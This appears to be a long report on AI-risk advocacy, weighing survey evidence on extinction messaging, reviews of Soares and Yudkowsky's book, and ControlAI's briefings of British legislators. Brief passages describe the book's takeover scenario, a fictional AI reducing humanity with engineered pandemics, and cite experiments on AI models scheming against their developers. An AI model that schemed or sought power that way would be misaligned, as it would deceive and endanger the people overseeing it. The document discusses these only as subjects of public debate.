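Critics of groups that speak openly about extinction often say that such talk draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. If they are right, this openness hurts other campaigners. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' argument step by step. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not from a neutral party, but it reconstructs the argument fairly.

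The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate the policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about systems that don't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

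Swoboda and colleagues see little support for the claim that fear of extinction drew investment to AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the growth and the fear to the release of ChatGPT. Even if the fear did attract investors, they argue, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and others with no company to protect also signed the 2023 extinction statement.

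Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's immediate harms, as it should if people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. Participants who saw headlines about AI catastrophe were just as worried about immediate harms as before, and people in the experiments worried much more about those harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction crowd out readers' other fears. It doesn't test the version of that idea that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, which is mostly about companies and politicians. A reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. An experiment with headlines also can't show what years of campaigning would do.

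Given this result, groups that warn openly about extinction need not worry much about undermining people who campaign on jobs or bias. But groups that lead with other concerns can point out that the same participants still cared more about immediate harms after reading that AI might kill everyone.

### Support for regulation

Most people say they want AI regulated, regardless of what they are told about extinction. Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans want rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slow AI development. In Britain, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, based on a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, describes a public that is worried about AI and wants it controlled.

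People's reasons for worrying about AI are mostly economic and don't depend on superintelligence. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* covers research by King's College London in which seven in ten people worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. One in five thought it would lead to civil unrest. Only 24 percent called AI positive for humanity, and 39 percent disagreed.

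Support is already so high that a message can raise it only a little, and a group that only wants people to say yes to "regulation" doesn't need to mention extinction. The open groups make larger requests, such as a ban on superintelligence, and the experiments discussed in this section don't test whether people who hear about extinction are more willing to back a ban than people who hear about jobs. The closest evidence is the Harvard survey's question about global priorities, where strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent during the event, but that question wasn't about a policy.

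Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring demand for policy, but they asked about jobs rather than extinction. Their survey experiment asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects and whether they wanted government to intervene, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about work and substantial demand for government action. They also noted that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. The partisan capture that moderates warned about had therefore evidently not happened on any large scale by early 2026, despite three years of public talk about extinction.

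Despite this support, the public gives AI low priority compared with other issues. When Seismic asked people in five countries to rank important problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore a view that 80 percent of voters hold if almost none of them will base their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it.

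Extinction warnings have not obviously changed this ranking. Trippenbach and his co-authors looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, around the Center for AI Safety's statement, but from a very low base, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero, even after the statement, until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been using a chatbot. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and a limited proxy for what the public cares about.

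### Willingness to act

Extinction messages have done worst with the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested how willing people were to act after seeing one of 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab reports in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) that environmental harm ranked first and extinction last. Job loss, which people bring up most often without prompting, ranked much lower than environmental harm.

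On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set its best argument at 100 and scored the others relative to it. Readers can tell from such an index how the arguments ranked, but not how much difference they made or what percentage of people were willing to act on each issue.

If the index shows each argument's effect as a share of the best one, scores of 100 for the environmental argument and 14 for extinction could reflect a large difference or a small one. If the environmental argument raised the share of people willing to act by 20 percentage points, extinction would have raised it by 2.8, and a campaign that chose extinction would miss most of the people it could have recruited. If the environmental argument raised it by only 3 points, extinction would have raised it by about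 0.4, a gap of 2.6 points. If each participant read one argument, a little over 300 people read each, and the margin of error on the difference between two arguments is around 7 points. With a gap of 2.6 points, the ranking might then be partly noise.

More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That figure combines all 11 arguments, so we can't tell from it whether the people who read about extinction signed less often.

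The lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. This is a correlation, because the lab randomized which argument people read but not how angry they became, and people who are quick to sign petitions may also be quick to anger. The finding does fit the ranking, since it is easier to be angry with a company that takes a town's water than with a machine that nobody has built.

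Environmental messages may also do better because they give people someone to contact. Waging Nonviolence points out that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, so there is always an official to write to. There is no such official for extinction risk. If that explains the difference, a group that warns openly of extinction could close some of the gap by attaching its warning to a specific request, such as an email to a named legislator before a vote. The lab compared arguments about harm without pairing them with requests, so its ranking can't show whether having someone to contact matters.

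News events can also change how the arguments rank. The lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images was at its peak. A trial held a month earlier or later might have ranked some of the arguments differently, though extinction probably would not have moved from last place to first.

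The lab has ties to the movement whose issue performed best. According to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund funding request for the project, the lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The Climate Emergency Fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration and random assignment protect against most of the ways these ties could distort a result, but whoever wrote the 11 arguments may have found it easier to write vividly about one subject than another.

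In the American message test by Trippenbach and co-authors, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk came last. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. A theme scored well if respondents picked its messages as most likely more often than as least likely. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to a security framing, scored modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

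This method makes people choose, which stops them from calling everything important. But it also means that some theme must come last, even if all six would move people to act or none would. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people are not especially good at. Outside a survey, people rarely compare a MIRI leaflet with three competing leaflets and choose one. Adults aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six, so the message may work better with some groups than with others.

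The two studies had similar results on extinction but different results on jobs, which came first in the American test and did much worse in the British one. The difference may be due to the countries, the methods or the choice of themes, since Trippenbach's list had nothing on the environment. Another possible explanation is that people in his focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A group that leads with job loss could therefore cause a lot of worry but prompt few letters to Congress.

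*From catastrophic to concrete* offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to play them down and cling to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with things that relate to their own lives, and they have no experience of superintelligence.

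The paper acknowledges that it infers these mechanisms from research on other subjects and has no direct experiment showing that they operate with AI. The first mechanism is particularly doubtful. If reminders of death made most people dismiss the message, Hoes and Gilardi's participants should not have become more concerned after reading about catastrophe. The paper also praises *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public, even though nuclear war is a very strong reminder of death. Its explanation is that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is reasonable, but if familiarity made the difference, the fear of death explains little.

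If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, it may shrink as people see more of what AI systems can do, whereas a fear of death would not. So the paper's own example gives groups that state extinction risk outright some reason to think their message will mobilise people better later than it did in 2025.

All four authors work for the organisations that produced the paper, and its acknowledgements name no funder. They fear catastrophe, as do the groups that warn openly of extinction, so they are less likely to have set out to make extinction messages look bad. But they are also recommending a strategy that their own organisations could carry out.

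They also concede one of Soares's main points, that public anger about immediate harms could produce shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, that satisfy voters but do nothing about catastrophic risk. They hope campaigners can steer that anger towards safety testing, independent audits and liability instead. Unless someone does so, a high score for willingness to act matters less to someone worried about extinction if the action is a petition against a data centre.

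### Trust in the speaker

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people trust a speaker more or less after hearing them say AI could kill everyone. This gap is serious because the advisers' fear of sounding weird and Soares's warning about evasion both rest on claims about trust.

Researchers know how to test public responses to messages about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether information about AI's environmental impact came from a scientist or a journalist. Measuring what advocacy groups lose by stating extinction risk outright would instead require the same speaker to give different messages to different people.

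The Harvard survey is indirect evidence that the audience took Soares seriously. People who had known only a little about the subject became more worried and more confident in their estimates, with confidence rising by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This probably would not have happened if they had thought he was a fool. But nobody asked them what they thought of him, and they had come to hear him, so they may already have been inclined to take him seriously.

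Groups that state extinction risk outright like to quote warnings from the leaders of AI companies. In Seismic's survey, 42 percent of respondents thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33 percent who thought they did. A listener who distrusts these companies may dismiss the warning as hype, or may find it more believable because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. The survey can't show which reaction is more common.

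In Seismic's survey, women were substantially more worried than men about AI's negative effects. Some people suspect that the warnings put listeners off because the best-known messengers are mostly men from the technology world, but under the simplest version of that theory, women would be less worried than men. The messengers could still be a problem, since women may have got their concern from elsewhere.

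A survey could test the main question cheaply. Researchers would give all participants the same biography of an invented expert and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would read the expert's warning about extinction, and the second would read a warning about cyberattacks. The third would read the cyberattack warning and then learn that the expert privately considers extinction the bigger danger. The researchers should ask about honesty and competence separately, because a blunt speaker might gain on one and lose on the other. Soares would expect the third group to think worst of the expert, while MIRI's advisers would expect the first group to.

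## The reception of MIRI's 2025 book

Little, Brown published Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, six months before the Harvard talk. In the book, subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the US, they gave the same warning to a much larger audience. Its sales, endorsements and reviews are the closest thing so far to a public test of stating extinction risk outright.

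Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that MIRI and its more cautious allies both say what they believe, and that each also happens to think its own message is better public relations.

The book's reception can show how people reacted to its bluntness, but not how much better or worse they would have reacted to a milder version, because nobody published one with the same authors, publisher and budget.

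### The thesis and the ask

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so it would almost certainly have goals that living humans are no use for. It would take the resources humans depend on, even if it didn't hate them. The book concludes that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

Much of the book is storytelling. Three chapters follow Sable, a fictional AI that reduces the human population with one engineered pandemic after another. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review for the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) considered these the book's best chapters.

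The authors want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence everywhere. Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, reports that they would outlaw owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the authors also want nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on countries that continue such work. MIRI put a draft treaty online when the book came out.

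### Publicity and sales

Soares started campaigning for the book months before its release. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he asked sympathisers to pre-order it, saying that pre-orders could get it onto the bestseller lists, which would help it get national attention.

The plan to make the book a bestseller worked, at least for a week. The book entered the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list at number 8, according to a copy of the list in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), and reached number 7 on the newspaper's combined print and e-book list. A forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* (the letters abbreviate the book's title), celebrated this as something that much of the community had "tried really hard" to bring about.

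The book did not make the top ten that Publishers Weekly (2025) compiled from BookScan sales data for the launch week. By BookScan's count, it sold fewer hardcovers that week than the tenth-place title, an America's Test Kitchen cookbook. This doesn't really conflict with the Times list, because the Times ranks cookbooks and self-help titles separately. Those categories took five of the ten places in Publishers Weekly, and four of the other five books appear in the same order in the Times's top five.

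Neither list gives the number of copies sold. Pre-orders also count towards a book's first week, so a devoted following can lift a title briefly without many other people buying it. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up by TheZvi, a blogger who had reviewed the book very favourably, gives early figures that put it at number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books and at number 2 in Britain, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon. These figures have the same problem, because people who buy a book with this title in its first days probably agree with much of it already.

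MIRI cared more about attention than sales. That winter, it told donors that millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, and that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

### What the former officials endorsed

In the full advance statements that Soares published on the book's website, the six national security professionals differ a good deal in how much of the argument they accept.

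| Endorser | Former post | View of the extinction claim | What the statement supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Special assistant to the president for national security affairs | Finds the case compelling | Collective action by governments |
| Fiona Hill | Senior director, National Security Council | Calls the analysis chilling and the book serious | Stepping back from the brink |
| R.P. Eddy | Director, National Security Council | Calls the book a warning but is still "betting on humanity" | Guardrails |
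| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the commander of US forces in Iraq | Describes the claim and praises the authors' credibility | Caution, and reading the book |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Calls the issue incredibly serious | Attention |
| Jack Shanahan | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Doubts it | Serious consideration of the authors' proposals |

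Only Wolfsthal comes close to endorsing the book's thesis. None of the six calls for a halt to AI development or a limit on chips, though the authors want both. Spaulding's one sentence is general enough to fit almost any book about a grave danger.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is the most informative of the six. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, though he allows that this may be a failure of imagination, and he still says that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. If many officials are like him, a group that states the extinction risk outright can fail to persuade them of it and still keep their respect and interest them in its proposals. A friendly quotation on a book jacket therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person quoted agrees that AI will kill everyone.

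All six had left the posts that gave them their prestige, and they did not face voters, unlike the elected officials, most of whom declined to comment.

Soares also suggests that the list surprised people in Washington, but his only evidence is a remark by a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 and was advising him on which names would impress officials there. As the endorsements arrived, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of the Overton window. The friend had rejected Soares's advice about candor, which makes the remark more credible than praise from an ally. But Soares chose the quotation, and he published it in an essay asking people to pre-order his book.

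### Objections to the argument

Some reviewers were very favourable to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though they had less reason to be kind than endorsers did. In The Times, the science editor Tom Whipple found the book's claims credible and could only hope that they were wrong. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that anyone who cares about the future should read it. The New Yorker and The Guardian both listed it among the best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

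Among critics who thought the argument was wrong, Collier went into the most detail. She describes herself as a rationalist, like the authors, and says she worries about superintelligent AI.

Collier's main objection concerns *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it in most or all intellectual work. The authors say humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence. Collier replies that this follows only if the jump is sudden. If AI improves gradually, even at a fairly quick pace, researchers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, and people will have chances to catch dangerous ones. The book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because she doesn't see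 how he can otherwise be certain of disaster.

Collier also thinks the book uses evidence selectively. It argues that AI systems are likely to have alien goals because companies grow them rather than craft them. But Yudkowsky already expected alien goals by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. Modern systems also learn from human writing, which might give them something closer to human values. The book cites the Bing chatbot's jealous outburst at a journalist without mentioning that companies have since made such hostility very rare. Collier accepts that the methods behind this improvement may fail on more powerful systems, but says the book should have mentioned them.

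A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered some of this criticism in an online discussion. The employee said that the way engineers build AI was never central to the argument, because any system capable of ending all wars or taking people to the stars would be extremely hard to make safe, and that growing such a system makes things worse. The employee compared this to playing a chess program, whose moves nobody can predict even though everyone knows it will win. The employee also said that the book and its online supplement had already dealt with the point about human writing. With this reply, the employee kept MIRI's position consistent but conceded part of Collier's complaint, because if the argument would be much the same for any kind of AI, the chapters about current systems support it less than they appear to.

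Another response, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, came from a long-time reader of Asterisk who welcomed detailed criticism but was disappointed by Collier's. This reader thought that Alexander and another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, had disputed particular points without neglecting the larger one.

Alexander recommended the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. Collier objects to this kind of support. She argues that the severe limits on chips follow from MIRI's specific beliefs about how AI will develop, so readers can't treat those beliefs as details. More mainstream AI safety groups, she writes, see MIRI's position as rejecting valuable work in favor of policies that nobody could implement and that would wreck the global economy if anyone did. If she is right about them, MIRI has lost standing with people who share its fear. But they object to its certainty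 and demands, not to its willingness to mention extinction.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the book's authors often say everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but sometimes drop the condition about techniques, as the title does. The reviewer was quite sympathetic to the first claim but thought the steps from it to the broader one were dubious. Bluntness did have a drawback here, because the shorter claim is harder to defend, though it is easier to remember.

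The Spectator's reviewer thought the authors' plan had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and scoffed at the idea that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Jacob Aron wrote in New Scientist that the argument was compelling but fatally flawed, and that people should spend their effort on problems such as climate change. In The Times Literary Supplement, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the situation worrying, though not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest.

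### Objections to the evidence and the tone

Other critics thought the authors hadn't shown enough for a reader to decide. Kraus (2025) titled a review for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors fail to make an evidence-based scientific case. Ian Leslie enjoyed the book but wrote in The Observer that he wasn't convinced that superintelligence was imminent, or that it would probably destroy humanity. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that the scenarios felt too bizarre to be true, though he admitted he couldn't be sure.

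The review by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, is a good example of what this kind of reader takes away. The reviewers decline to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because well-qualified experts disagree and the book relies on parables and science fiction. But they agree that money, optimism and the difficulty of picturing an abstract danger are driving AI companies to act recklessly. Like Shanahan, they accept a good part of the book's message without accepting its central claim about extinction.

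Complaints about tone were harsher. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. In a Washington Post review excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron wrote that the parables sometimes read like gibberish and that the instructions are vague. She thought the book often sounded like a complaint from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". MIRI's advisers had predicted roughly this reaction when they told its staff not to seem weird.

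Some people who wanted the book to succeed disliked the writing too. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but is "such a chore to read". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was written by a blogger who had been excited about the book and hoped it would clearly explain how modern AI works and why experts are afraid of it, but was disappointed. Leslie, however, found the book a lot of fun, and Whipple thought it sometimes read like a thriller. Since reviewers disagreed so much about the prose, the complaints may have more to do with the parables and Yudkowsky's style than with the subject, and a book in a different style could have made the same claim.

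### Objections to the authors' motives

Of these critics, only Watkins focuses mainly on the authors' motives. He describes the book as a plan to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy books in airports, by leaving out his disreputable associates and his more alarming opinions. Watkins cites the absence of nuclear strikes on data centres as an example. This is weak evidence that the book hides the use of force, because the Spectator's reviewer gave its proposal for military strikes as a main reason for rejecting the plan.

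Watkins also makes a more personal charge, that Yudkowsky was always really writing about his own fear of death, not about AI. He quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his younger brother died in 2004. But Watkins also says Yudkowsky is very serious about AI killing everyone, so the charge is self-deception more than lying. It doesn't affect whether Yudkowsky's argument is correct, since someone terrified of death can still be right about what might cause it.

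The review in Arc argues, on better grounds, that the authors play down their transhumanism and their view that safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable in order to build a coalition against AI development now. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to go beyond present human limits. MIRI criticises other groups for this kind of selective emphasis, although it is playing down its hopes rather than its fears. The reviewer strongly disagrees with the authors' transhumanism but still advises against dismissing them.

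The critical and mixed reviews can be sorted by their main objection:

| Main objection | Reviews | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The argument or remedy is wrong | Collier, The Spectator, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Aron, Marcus | 5 |
| The evidence is thin | Kraus, Ethics Unwrapped, Becker, Leslie, Levy | 5 |
| The tone or writing is poor | Byron in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Transformer, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Marche | 4 |
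| The motive is suspect | Watkins | 1 |
| The authors play down some of their aims | Arc | 1 |

Of these 16 reviews, one mainly questions the authors' good faith and another does so in part. The count is approximate because it leaves out passing insults and several reviews could go in more than one row. Becker called the book condescending and shallow and its authors "just wrong," but wrote that they were earnest and not grifters.

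These reviews fit Soares's claim that people who say what they really fear don't come across as dishonest. But nobody has counted accusations of bad faith in reviews of a book that leads with jobs or cyberattacks, and they might be just as rare. Yudkowsky also had an unusually good defence against that accusation, because he had been saying much the same thing in public for about 20 years.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), make a cruder accusation. Religion News Service quotes them as saying that some people who sign statements about AI risk are hyping the technology to raise money, and they name Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, as someone who wants funding for his research centre. MIRI reported that it lost money on the book, which is a fair rebuttal to any claim that it was after royalties, but not to the charge about donations, because MIRI made the book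 a centrepiece of its winter appeal.

### Whether officials noticed

MIRI told its donors that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It did not name the members, and it acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much of this would turn into action.

A European who spends much of his time briefing ministers' advisers and senior civil servants gave a much less encouraging account in an online discussion. The only policymaker in his circles who had ever brought up the book was Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs the British parliament's all-party group on AI. He thought Clement-Jones was probably sympathetic already. He estimated that about 2 percent of the policymakers he deals with had heard enough about the danger to have an opinion, and that another 10 percent or so had heard something, mostly from people who dismiss it. The remaining 88 percent, including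 people in very important AI governance jobs, had never discussed it.

One informant can't establish those percentages. He doesn't say how many policymakers he had in mind. If he knew 50 and one of them, or 2 percent, mentioned the book, the share of similar officials who would mention it could still be as high as about one in ten. Some may have read it and said nothing to him. His experience is European, whereas MIRI aimed most of its policy work at the US federal government. He briefs policymakers himself and concludes that more people should, which gives him a mild interest in finding them uninformed.

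His report is still good evidence against the hope that the book, a bestseller with famous endorsers, would make its subject common knowledge among people who govern AI. If that had happened in Europe, someone in his job would have heard about it from more than one person. His account also supports Alfour's view that most politicians have never heard the argument.

The adviser thinks the dispute between blunt and cautious messages is real but secondary, because far too few people brief policymakers. That would be right only if officials were equally willing to meet blunt and cautious groups.

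## ControlAI's briefings of legislators in Britain and Canada

Since late 2024, ControlAI's staff have been asking British legislators for meetings, telling them that AI could cause human extinction, and requesting their signatures. This tests how willing legislators are to meet a group that states the risk outright. Because the group took this approach in every briefing counted, the figures can show whether candor fails, but not whether a milder opening would have done better.

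### From cold email to briefing

In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author describe the campaign's five steps. Staff email legislators they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and help them act in parliament.

The fullest account of the meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. García Martínez briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. A little over a third were MPs, and about as many were members of the House of Lords. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

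She began by looking for legislators with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold emails worked better than she expected. Persistence helped, because legislators receive so much mail that one who ignores two emails may just be busy. She says nobody has ever been angry with her for following up. She also tries to end each 45-minute briefing by asking who else might be interested.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could kill everyone. The legislator would probably ask "How so?", and she thinks a campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly alone. Instead, she hands over the 2023 extinction statement and lets the legislator read the list of signatories. Some legislators are surprised, even uncomfortable, to find the heads of the companies building the technology among them. She then explains how engineers grow AI systems and why people might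 lose control of them, with Apollo's experiments on scheming AI models as an example.

García Martínez's view partly matches that of the advisers who warned MIRI that bluntness would damage its credibility. She agrees that the extinction claim sounds abrupt when it comes from a campaigner with nothing to back it up, but she responds by relying on the credibility of scientists rather than changing the subject to cyberattacks or jobs. Her results therefore apply to a warning backed by eminent scientists, and a group without that backing might do worse.

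### What legislators knew and objected to

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Legislators welcomed the chance to ask what they called "silly questions". Several said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing about the risks was refreshing. This fits Alfour's theory that ignorance is the main obstacle.

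Some legislators objected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Others found the technology unimpressive, including a member of staff who told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One legislator was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Another response was that governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet, so they had little hope of managing something as powerful as AI. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

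By her account, none of these people dismissed the subject as too absurd to discuss, but those who found the email ridiculous probably never agreed to meet her. She also warns that British legislators are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judges a meeting by what the legislator does next, such as introducing a colleague or offering to host an event.

By that standard the meetings went well, since one in three of the legislators signed the statement.

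### Where the signatures came from

According to lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved assemblies. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed.

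The meetings can't account for all the signatures. Even if none of the people at 160 meetings had supported the campaign beforehand, a rate of 48.5 percent would give only about 78 signatures. The exact number of meetings is a little higher, but ten more would add only about five signatures. At least 47 or so of the signatories must therefore have come another way. ControlAI thinks that emails from constituents brought in 5 to 10 of them. The other 40 or so, nearly a third of all signatories, signed by email or before a meeting had properly started. Their signatures are evidence that legislators find the statement easy to sign, but not that the briefings persuade anyone.

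The briefings seem to have become more effective. If one in three of the first 70 legislators signed, they supplied about 23 of the 78 signatures. The other 55 would have come from the next 90 meetings, a rate of about 60 percent. Some of the early group may have signed late, which would make the improvement look bigger than it was. García Martínez and her colleagues kept revising their pitch, and they could also show each new legislator a longer list of signatories. Soares would expect the list to matter, because he thinks people take social cues about which beliefs are respectable.

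It is harder to say how often legislators agree to a meeting. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the group started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700 across five chambers, so 160 meetings would mean that about 9 percent met with ControlAI. The invented example used earlier to compare open and moderated groups assumed 20 percent, more than twice that rate, but its 50 percent rate of support after meetings is almost the same as ControlAI's. Three people can hold only a limited number of meetings, though, and more legislators might have agreed if more staff had been asking.

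Support among MPs varies widely by party. ControlAI's list of supporters in May 2026 named 44 MPs, up from the 35 that Alfour's critic counted a few months earlier. It included all four Green and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024, but only about 25 of the more than 400 elected for Labour, three Conservatives and one Liberal Democrat. Conservatives are much more common among the peers on the list, who include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Support crosses party lines, but the share of MPs who back the statement is highest in small parties with no prospect of running the government.

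In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. Growth had apparently slowed, or the group had stopped updating the figure.

### How candid a signature is

The first sentence of the statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Someone who thinks these experts are wrong could still sign it truthfully, because the experts did state it. The only danger the signatories assert themselves is in the third sentence, which warns that superintelligence threatens national and global security.

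García Martínez uses the same device in briefings, but with a different effect. These are candid, so after 45 minutes discussing loss of control, a legislator knows what the visitor believes. But a voter who later sees the legislator's name under the statement can't tell whether the legislator shares that belief, which lets a cautious politician sign while staying close to a security framing.

Supporters describe the signatures in different ways. lgonza and the co-author call the text a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", which overstates its content. Sobel, a Labour MP who has signed, was more accurate in PoliticsHome in July 2026, describing a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to global and national security.

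Some signatories have gone well beyond the text they signed. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked the government to declare publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He also wanted Britain to prevent its development on British soil and seek an international ban. In the same debate (also in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026), Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, shared another peer's concern about what chatbots do to children but said she was "even more worried" about superintelligence. Her ranking is the opposite of what advocates expect from legislators when they lead with near-term harms.

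Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, compares the danger to nuclear war and calls for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He was retiring from the Lords when he wrote it, so he risked little politically. He has also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement.

Baroness Berger, who leads the parliamentary campaign, has broader aims. She told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admit could be an existential threat. But when she described success, she began with serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, followed by official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. These aims are compatible with each other, but they are quite different from Miotti's.

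These speeches and articles are better evidence than the signatures are that politicians can voice fear of extinction without being dismissed. But they come from a handful of people, most of them peers, who don't stand for election.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Two of the eight did not recruit members of parliament at all. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. The remaining six can be compared by dividing the number of supporters by the length of the campaign.

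| Campaign | Cause | Parliamentary supporters | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
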